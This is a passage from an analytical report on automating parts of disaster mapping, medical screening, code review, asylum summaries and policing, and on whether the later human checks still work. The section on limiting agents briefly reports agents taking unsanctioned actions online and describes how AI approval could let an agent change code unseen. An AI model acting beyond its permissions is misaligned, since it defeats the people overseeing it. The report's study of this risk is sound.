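Local reporting supports only part of this claim. In Manabat's *Red Cross continues large-scale relief efforts in CNMI*, Nick Junquera, a Red Cross official on Saipan, confirmed that damage records mattered: "We match what people tell us with the damage assessments we've done." The article also reports that the organisation's teams had logged more than 4,000 assessments and went out repeatedly. That number is close to the company's 4,135, so some of the records may be the same, but neither of Manabat's articles mentions AI. Isla Public Media (2026) also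 describes Red Cross teams surveying homes village by village. The Red Cross may have used the AI labels to decide some grants, or only to help plan its teams' visits.

If the labels did decide grants, the line between minor and major damage was critical, because a family on the wrong side of it got nothing. That line is hard to draw from above. In the hurricane comparison described earlier, people looking at drone and satellite images of the same building often disagreed about which side it fell on.

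The totals can't show whether this happened. About 2,230 households on Saipan and Tinian received grants, while the AI had put 3,258 homes in the two qualifying categories. Some families may not have applied, some homes may have been empty or second homes, and inspectors may have changed some labels.

Residents whose records were missing or wrong could report damage by phone or apply in person, and the Red Cross could send a team back to the house. But caseworkers had trouble confirming addresses because parts of the islands have no formal house numbers. Even when a resident described the damage accurately, a caseworker could compare it with the record for the wrong building.

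### Whether a late or partial map would be better

An agency might reasonably reject these maps because of how much damage they can miss compared with field surveys, but it would then have to wait for a better map or use one that covers less ground. *Disaster Assessment Critical Part of Disaster Relief Operations*, from the American Red Cross, reports that the organization made more than 225,000 door-to-door assessments after Hurricane Ian and found over 22,000 homes with major damage or worse, about one in every ten visited. It was still finishing this work weeks after the storm.

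The gain in area at UNOSAT allows a rough comparison between a partial map and an inaccurate one. Suppose a disaster affects seven districts of equal size. Analysts working alone have time to map one, where they find 80% of the damaged buildings. A model covers all seven but finds only 43% of the damaged buildings, the rate in the Turkish check.

| Where the damage is | Found by analysts in one district | Found by the model in all seven |
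|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 11% | 43% |
| Half in one district, which the analysts choose | 40% | 43% |

The model is far more useful when nobody knows where the worst damage is. If fire crews and residents have already identified the worst district, the analysts find almost as much damage as the model does, probably with fewer false alarms.

The partial map also has the advantage of leaving six districts blank, so a manager can see that nobody has examined them and will probably send someone. The model's map labels many buildings in those districts "intact", including more than half of the damaged ones. It is the better map only if the manager treats unflagged buildings as unchecked and keeps some crews free to visit them.

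The case for accepting errors also depends on how much time the model saves, which can be less than its processing speed suggests. In Florida, the images took about a day to arrive and the model took minutes. GiveDirectly paid people within days of inviting them, about four weeks after Helene. On Saipan and Tinian, the companies had finished processing the images by 22 April, according to FlyGuys' *Rapid Disaster Intelligence*, but the Red Cross did not begin its grants until 11 May.

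An agency deciding which streets to send rescue crews to on the first day may have nothing better than the model's map. An agency that won't pay grants for another 19 days has time to visit the homes the model labelled as having minor damage and a random sample of those it labelled as intact.

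## Medical screening: trials of automating one reading

Screening programmes find out about many of their mistakes, whereas an agency that doesn't visit unflagged homes may never learn how many damaged ones its map missed. A woman who has breast cancer despite a clear-looking mammogram will usually be diagnosed later, when she notices symptoms or attends another screening. Her diagnosis goes into a cancer registry, where researchers can match it to the earlier image. Programmes are also large enough for researchers to randomly assign tens of thousands of people to a reading with or without AI. Medicine therefore has the strongest evidence on what happens to people after a model takes over part of a process.

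### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could pick out the images that need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

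After each examination, software randomly assigned the images to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after reading the images without them. If Transpara failed to produce a score, the examination got standard double reading.

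The radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for more tests, and they could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The model fully automated the choice between one reader and two, but at least one person still read every image.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to influence their readings, expecting them to miss fewer cancers when the score was high and to recall fewer healthy women when it was low. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to miss a cancer she would otherwise have found, as happened in the reader experiments described earlier, and there would be no second reader to catch it. The researchers had to follow the women for two years to find out whether this was happening.

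### Cancers that appeared later

MASAI randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women, as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
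|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 versus 83,231).

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result just met that standard. Chance could easily explain the difference of 11 cases, though the university's announcement emphasises the 12% reduction.

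Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, but it can rise without women benefiting. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have grown and harmed the woman later, so finding them early could help her. Finding the others also raises sensitivity, but they might never have made her ill, and treating them does harm.

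Lång and colleagues raised this concern at the interim analysis, when the AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group. None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Whether anyone needs to read the low scores

The interim results suggest a further saving.

| Risk score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
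|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

Three-quarters of the women had examinations that scored 1 to 7. If radiologists had not read these examinations, 253 women without cancer would have avoided a recall, but six of the 244 cancers would have been missed.

The true loss could be higher, because the table includes only cancers that the radiologists found. In earlier tests of the same version of Transpara, only 45% of interval cancers came from examinations that scored 10, so examinations with lower scores include more cancers than the table shows. Readers also used information that wasn't available to the model. In the single-reading group, 114 recalls were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump.

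A software update can change who gets a second reader. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7, the one MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The two versions performed almost identically on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed.

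The 16 radiologists in MASAI all worked at one centre, and most were experienced. Twelve read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI if results stay good. Fewer readings could also give new radiologists less practice, a concern Bainbridge raised about plant operators. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun using the method.

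### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some chest X-ray software writes the report without a radiologist when it classifies an image as normal with enough confidence, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. This is one-sided deferral. The software never reports disease on its own, so all its unsupervised errors are missed cases rather than false alarms.

The software scores each image for signs of abnormality. To choose a cut-off, testers run it on images with known findings and look for a score that almost no abnormal image falls below. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but leaves radiologists with more normal images to read. Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that before his team's 2024 study, nobody knew the appropriate cut-off.

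HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the tool in that study could remove between 24.5% and 52.7% of normal images, depending on the threshold. Removing half of the normal images would have spared the hospital's radiologists from reading more than 20% of all chest X-rays. Plesner said in RSNA's press release that the tool could do this with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists make now. However, the team also found that the tool's errors were more serious on average.

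The same group had tested another product, ChestLink, in 2023. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives the sample as 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal X-rays, and ChestLink's sensitivity as 99.1%. AuntMinnie reports that it could clear up to 28% of the normal images. At those rates, it would have cleared about 120 normal images and 10 abnormal ones, so roughly one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. Plesner said none of the mistakes was major. The proportion of wrong reports would be lower in ordinary use, because most of the X-rays in this sample were abnormal.

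A much larger British study compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports that ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had called normal. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had called abnormal. Fifteen of those disagreements were clinically significant, or about one for every 670 images it cleared.

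That apparently low rate doesn't include disease that both ChestLink and the clinician missed. MASAI could count shared misses because some women returned with cancers diagnosed between screenings. The chest X-ray studies compared software with reports or other readings of existing images, and Plesner wants hospitals to test such a tool on new patients before using it widely.

### Eye screening without a specialist

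Diabetes can damage the retina before a person notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for this damage and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The main trial supporting authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both of which met the targets set in advance.

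The system only assesses whether a patient needs a specialist. After a positive result, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eyes and decides whether and how to treat them. After a negative result, the patient repeats the test in a year.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 174 of them and miss 26. It would also refer 74 people who don't have the disease. The missed patients would not see a specialist, but they would get another test the following year, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the later test to help.

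Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the system's developer (now Digital Diagnostics), has said that the company accepts liability for the system's performance and carries malpractice insurance. A company can accept liability more easily for a bounded step, because it can measure how often the system is wrong and price the risk. This gives patients someone to hold liable for a wrong result, but it does much less for a patient who is correctly referred and then waits too long for an appointment, since that failure happens after the hand-off.

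### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals is a rare attempt to remove human review in planned stages, though it isn't a screening trial. The state announced it in January 2026 with a company called Doctronic. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system checks her prescription history and asks about her health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. In the later stages, the system can both decide on a renewal and send it straight to the pharmacy.

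Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list of about 190 drugs it can renew also excludes injections and medicines for pain and ADHD.

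State and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to renew prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the system to the same standard as a physician.

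In the first of three phases, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says this phase covers the first 250 patients, but Becker's says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. For the second phase, Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the decisions are made. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, and that the third phase will use random sampling. If 20 renewals in 1,000 were wrong, a full review could find all of them, while a 10% sample would contain about two.

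Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing 720. The first physician would question about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval.

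The 97% agreement rate is a generous measure. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem that it failed to ask about. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal some of those problems.

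In the other 28% of cases, the system didn't recommend renewal, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, physicians' agreement with the old system will be a poor guide to how often they would agree with the retuned one.

After about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. But a clinician had to authorise every renewal during that time, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of what will happen once that requirement ends. Even if 250 reviewed renewals contained no serious errors, by the rule of three the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

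Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April it called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah office has since set up a working group with the board. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state also had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### Endoscopists working without AI again

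All these arrangements leave some cases to people, who may become worse at handling them if they get used to the model's help. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with this help and 40.4% without it.

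Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, which covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists. All were done without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced it or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

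This is what Bainbridge would have predicted, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season, the workload or the mix of patients. If the patients in the second period were healthier in ways the adjustment didn't capture, doctors would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts.

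Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a prompt and searched less carefully when the AI was off, rather than lost the ability to spot an adenoma. Practice without AI would be a sensible remedy for lost skill, but a reminder at the start of the procedure might be enough to correct a habit. A better study would randomly assign centres to use AI or not, then compare how their doctors perform without it at several points over a year or more.

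### What other work lacks

MASAI is good evidence for replacing two readers with one when the remaining reader is a specialist. A damage-mapping team or an office may have only one person doing the step. If a model replaces that person, nobody looks at the case. That is closer to what the chest X-ray software does, and the evidence for it is weaker.

Transpara also had better training data than most damage models. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsy results for over 10,000 cancers. Some of the marked areas were in earlier mammograms where the cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. A model can learn from those examples to find things that people overlook. xBD has no such examples because people labeled it from the images alone.

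The images in a screening programme also change little from one year to the next. MASAI used one type of mammography machine and standard views of each breast. A damage model may get satellite images after one storm and drone images after the next, and the buildings in them may be unlike any in its training data.

Swedish women are invited back for screening every 18 to 24 months and can see a doctor in between, so a patient missed at one screening usually has another chance to be diagnosed. A family whose damaged house is missed in a survey can also ask for help, but a second survey two years later would be far too late. An error in an office document may never have a noticeable effect that prompts anyone to check it.

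Disaster agencies could still count their misses the way MASAI did. The closest equivalent to an interval cancer is a building the map didn't flag, whose owner later makes an insurance claim or applies for a permit to repair storm damage. An agency that kept its maps could check them against those records a year later and count the buildings it had missed, though it would undercount them in places where few people have insurance or apply for permits.

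## Office and software work: when people cannot keep up with the automated step

In the Swedish screening trial, the model saved radiologists time because the number of mammograms stayed the same. When a model speeds up writing or programming, people usually produce more, and someone at the next step has to check it all.

Suppose an office produces 100 documents a day, of which five are faulty. A reviewer can check 100 a day and catches four of the five, so one faulty document gets through each day. A model then doubles the output without changing the error rate. If she must check every document, the office still finishes only 100 a day, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. If she checks only half and the rest go out unchecked, six faulty documents get through each day instead of one. Hiring a second reviewer would use up part of the saving, so the office may be tempted to give the checking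 to a model as well.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep good records of this problem because programmers routinely check each other's work. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and colleagues can inspect it before it is merged into the shared program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a target for developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

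The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many requests. The requests were also larger, with the median growing from 35 changed lines to 61.

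| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more requests (about 65, up from 39), but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

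The work slowed down at first. For pull requests that received written comments, the time it took for 90% to be finished rose from about 63 hours to 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The time for all pull requests recovered because fewer of them received written comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

Despite this, the usual signs of quality barely changed. Developers merged AI-written requests about as often as others, and the share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once approval has become easier, and developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem with it. The researchers had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain. It's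 also possible that the lost reviews had rarely caught anything serious.

AI review might make up for some of the lost human checks, but researchers have only begun to test how well it finds bugs. If the reviewing model tends to overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code, the second check adds little. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

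The study covered one company with no limit on its AI spending, where developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

Public projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. For the heaviest users of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

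*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, the review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, based on 278,790 review conversations. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

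### More code, but few more releases

The gains from AI tools shrink at each step from writing code to releasing a finished program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to match developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, the number of lines changed rose to 17.3 times its earlier level, pull requests to 2.5 times, and releases, the packaged versions of a program, to only 1.3 times.

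Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. In a simple version where code and human work have equal weight, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both would double output, but doubling only the code raises it to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to only 1.26.

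Review is one of the human stages that could hold back releases, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. A project that publishes a new version every month can put more changes into each one without releasing more often. AI tools also tend to write wordier code, so counting lines overstates how much more work developers are doing. The researchers found more new apps in the major app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

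The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output, and nearly all of the increase made it through review, partly because people reviewed a smaller share of the work. Developers there could meet their target without the company showing that customers received twice as much useful software.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In 2024, the UK Home Office tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The transcripts can be more than 50 pages long. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group. That implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

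Officials had to consult the transcript for evidence and weren't allowed to decide a claim from the summary alone, so the tool didn't formally replace any part of their work. The summary didn't cite transcript pages, which some officials said limited the time they saved. The evaluation relied on times that officials recorded themselves and didn't measure how much of each transcript they read, so the 23 minutes saved could have come from finding relevant passages faster or from reading fewer of them.

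Before officials saw any summaries, specialists checked them all and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 23% of users said they weren't fully confident in the summaries. A sample of decisions was of similar quality with and without the tool, but because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, the pilot provides little evidence on how officials handle faulty ones. The time saving also leaves out the specialists' work.

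*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the tool went into wider use in April 2026 and that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed the Home Office's checks. If those 203 were a random sample, the failure rate across all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. The rate in the pilot was 9%, but the Home Office may have used a different standard then, so the rise doesn't prove that the summaries got worse.

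The amount of checking had changed far more. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, says that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This leaves the officials handling the cases to catch almost all the faulty summaries. They can detect an invented fact by searching the transcript for it, but to find an omitted one they have to read the parts that the summary left out, which takes up the time the tool was supposed to save.

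EIN, a UK immigration-law information service, quotes a legal opinion saying that the Home Office's tools "create new text" instead of only organising the source material. A tool that only marked relevant passages would at least keep officials reading the applicant's own words. Illingworth explains that applicants can correct the interview record but don't see the summary, so they can't correct it. Open Rights Group says the Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses a summary.

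According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office told the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and can't use the tools in isolation. The Home Office also said it regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations. The UK's borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year.

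### Screening research abstracts

Researchers can measure a model's missed cases much more easily in systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Reviewers screen thousands of titles and abstracts, discard the irrelevant ones and read the remaining papers in full. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains that the screening step suits a language model because the texts are short and fairly standard, and the answer is either "include" or "exclude".

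In screening, as in damage mapping, people later find the false alarms but not the missed cases, so *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* prioritizes sensitivity over precision.

Developers can test a model on a review that people have already completed and count how many of the relevant studies it finds. The table combines results from three papers. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested the next three models, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* tested the last two.

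| Model | Tested on | Sensitivity | Reduction in screening work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One review and two updates | 100% | 65–85% |
| Llama 3.1 | Five reviews | 90–100% | 62–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Five reviews | 90–100% | 65–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Five reviews | 77–89% | 76–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | A sample from one review | 80% | Not given |
| Llama 3.3 | The same sample | 67.5% | Not given |

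GPT-4o's 100% sensitivity was for the studies that people included after reading the full papers. Its sensitivity ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the abstracts that people kept at the first stage. The lower figures are less worrying because people later rejected the papers whose abstracts the model had dropped.

The high scores are also less certain than they look, because some reviews contain very few relevant studies. One of the five reviews had only 20. A model that found all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 15%, by the rule of three.

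Results also depend on the instructions the model receives. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts and found an average sensitivity of 83.6% and specificity of 36.6%. The prompts with the best F1 scores had a sensitivity of 72.2%, so a team that chose its prompt by F1 would miss more than a quarter of the relevant studies. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that most published tests used models that are now out of date. Newer models may well do better, but a team still needs to test the model and prompt it plans to use.

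Checking a random sample of excluded abstracts is a weak test here. Another of the five reviews had 32 relevant studies among 3,096 records. Suppose a model excluded 2,500 records, including three relevant ones. A random sample of 300 exclusions would contain none of those three about two-thirds of the time. The team would learn more by having people screen a batch independently, or by testing the model on an earlier review of a similar topic. Neither check would reveal studies that both the people and the model missed.

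### When one step takes a person two days

Checking an abstract is quick, but models are taking on much longer pieces of work. The programming tools that Demirer and colleagues studied show this change. In 2022, autocomplete suggested code as a developer typed, so she could accept or reject each suggestion. Later, agents wrote and edited code alongside her. The newest agents work on their own and return a whole pull request.

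METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives one measure of this growth in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model several times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

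GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that model's horizon to be "at least 16 hours", or two working days, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

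The horizon describes how long the work would take a person, and a model that succeeds is typically several times faster. A reviewer could therefore receive two days' work in much less than two days. The measure is a poor guide to office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

Half of the attempts at a task of that length would fail, so someone has to identify the failures. Suppose a reviewer always recognises a failed attempt and asks the model to try again. She needs two checks on average for each usable result. If each check takes two hours, she spends four hours on work that would have taken her 16 hours, but if each check takes eight hours, she saves no time.

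Having the model retry a failed task may not help, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office could avoid many wasted checks by recording which kinds of task the model keeps failing and giving those to people.

Reviewers are also more tempted to check only the final result when a step is long. A reviewer might run a new program and see that it works without reading the code, which leaves every earlier part of the work unchecked, as in the theory of chained steps.

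### Limiting what an agent can do

Longer steps often require a model to use tools, which makes the step harder to keep bounded. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. An agent may be able to run programs, change files or send messages, while a damage classifier can only return a label for each building.

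An agent told to label buildings and do nothing else still has its other abilities. The agency has to enforce the limit with permissions. For example, it can let the agent read the images and write to one file, but give it no email account or internet access. Similarly, the autonomous coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied could create pull requests but couldn't publish a release. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

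Permissions limit what an agent can do while it works, but the code it writes can have effects later. Faulty code can delete a customer's records as soon as the program runs. A person who has to approve each change has a chance to stop faulty code before then. If another model can approve changes, an agent that is officially allowed only to propose them may be able to alter the program without anyone reading the code.

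## Four cases in which the later human check failed

Requiring a person to approve the output of an automated step protects people only if that person can find out when the output is wrong. In Detroit, Australia, the US home insurance market and Louisiana, people acted on a wrong result from an earlier step because the later check failed or never took place. These cases became known because they went wrong, so they can show how a formally required check can fail to catch errors, but not how often this happens.

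### A face match and a line-up in Detroit

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of photographs and returns the photographs that most resemble it. This automates the search, but officers are then supposed to find out whether any of the people in those photographs committed the crime.

The software flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man on 2018 security video from a Shinola watch store, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The state police warned in their report that the match was not a positive identification. A Detroit detective then arranged a photo line-up for a security contractor who had watched the video but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant.

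The line-up, like the software, compared Williams's face with the man in the video, so the contractor could easily make the same mistake. The magistrate was a further check, but he depended on what the detective told him. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes a lawsuit that the civil liberties group later helped to bring. The suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application.

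Even a real eyewitness adds little after a face search, because the search picks people who look like the criminal, whether or not they are guilty. An innocent person suspected because of a fingerprint probably looks no more like the criminal than the others in the line-up do.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If she would pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt to 88%. If an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, her choice raises it only to 54%. An officer who treats the two line-ups as equally good evidence will be far too confident in the second.

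ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and says that one led to every wrongful arrest involving this technology in Detroit. The organisation represented Williams, so it isn't a neutral source, but its objection applies however accurate the software is. A better search program may even make the problem worse when the criminal's photo isn't in the database, because it will find a closer lookalike.

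Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU of Michigan reported when the case ended that all three people known to have been wrongfully arrested in Detroit after a face match were Black. One was eight months pregnant when police accused her of carjacking.

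At first Williams wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The settlement also ended his claims against the detective and the police chief, and none of the three admitted liability.

### What Detroit changed

The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the settlement and the new police rules as attachments. Officers may now request a face search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Shoplifting isn't on the list, so the search that led police to Williams would no longer be allowed.

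The most important rule is that before holding a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the face match links the suspect to the crime. Only someone who saw the criminal in person can be the witness. The officer running the line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photos one at a time without mentioning facial recognition.

Those last precautions stop an officer from steering the witness, but they don't stop the witness from picking a lookalike. The rules also keep photos derived from a face search out of the line-up, but a different photo of the same lookalike would still look like the criminal. The protection therefore depends mostly on the supervisor insisting on other evidence. Police also need more than a match and a line-up to make an arrest or request a warrant.

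Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a match before it goes to the detective. They may catch a careless choice, but all three compare the same two faces. Two commanding officers must later approve any arrest on a form with boxes for DNA and fingerprint matches, phone records and witness statements. This second check is more promising because it calls for a different kind of evidence.

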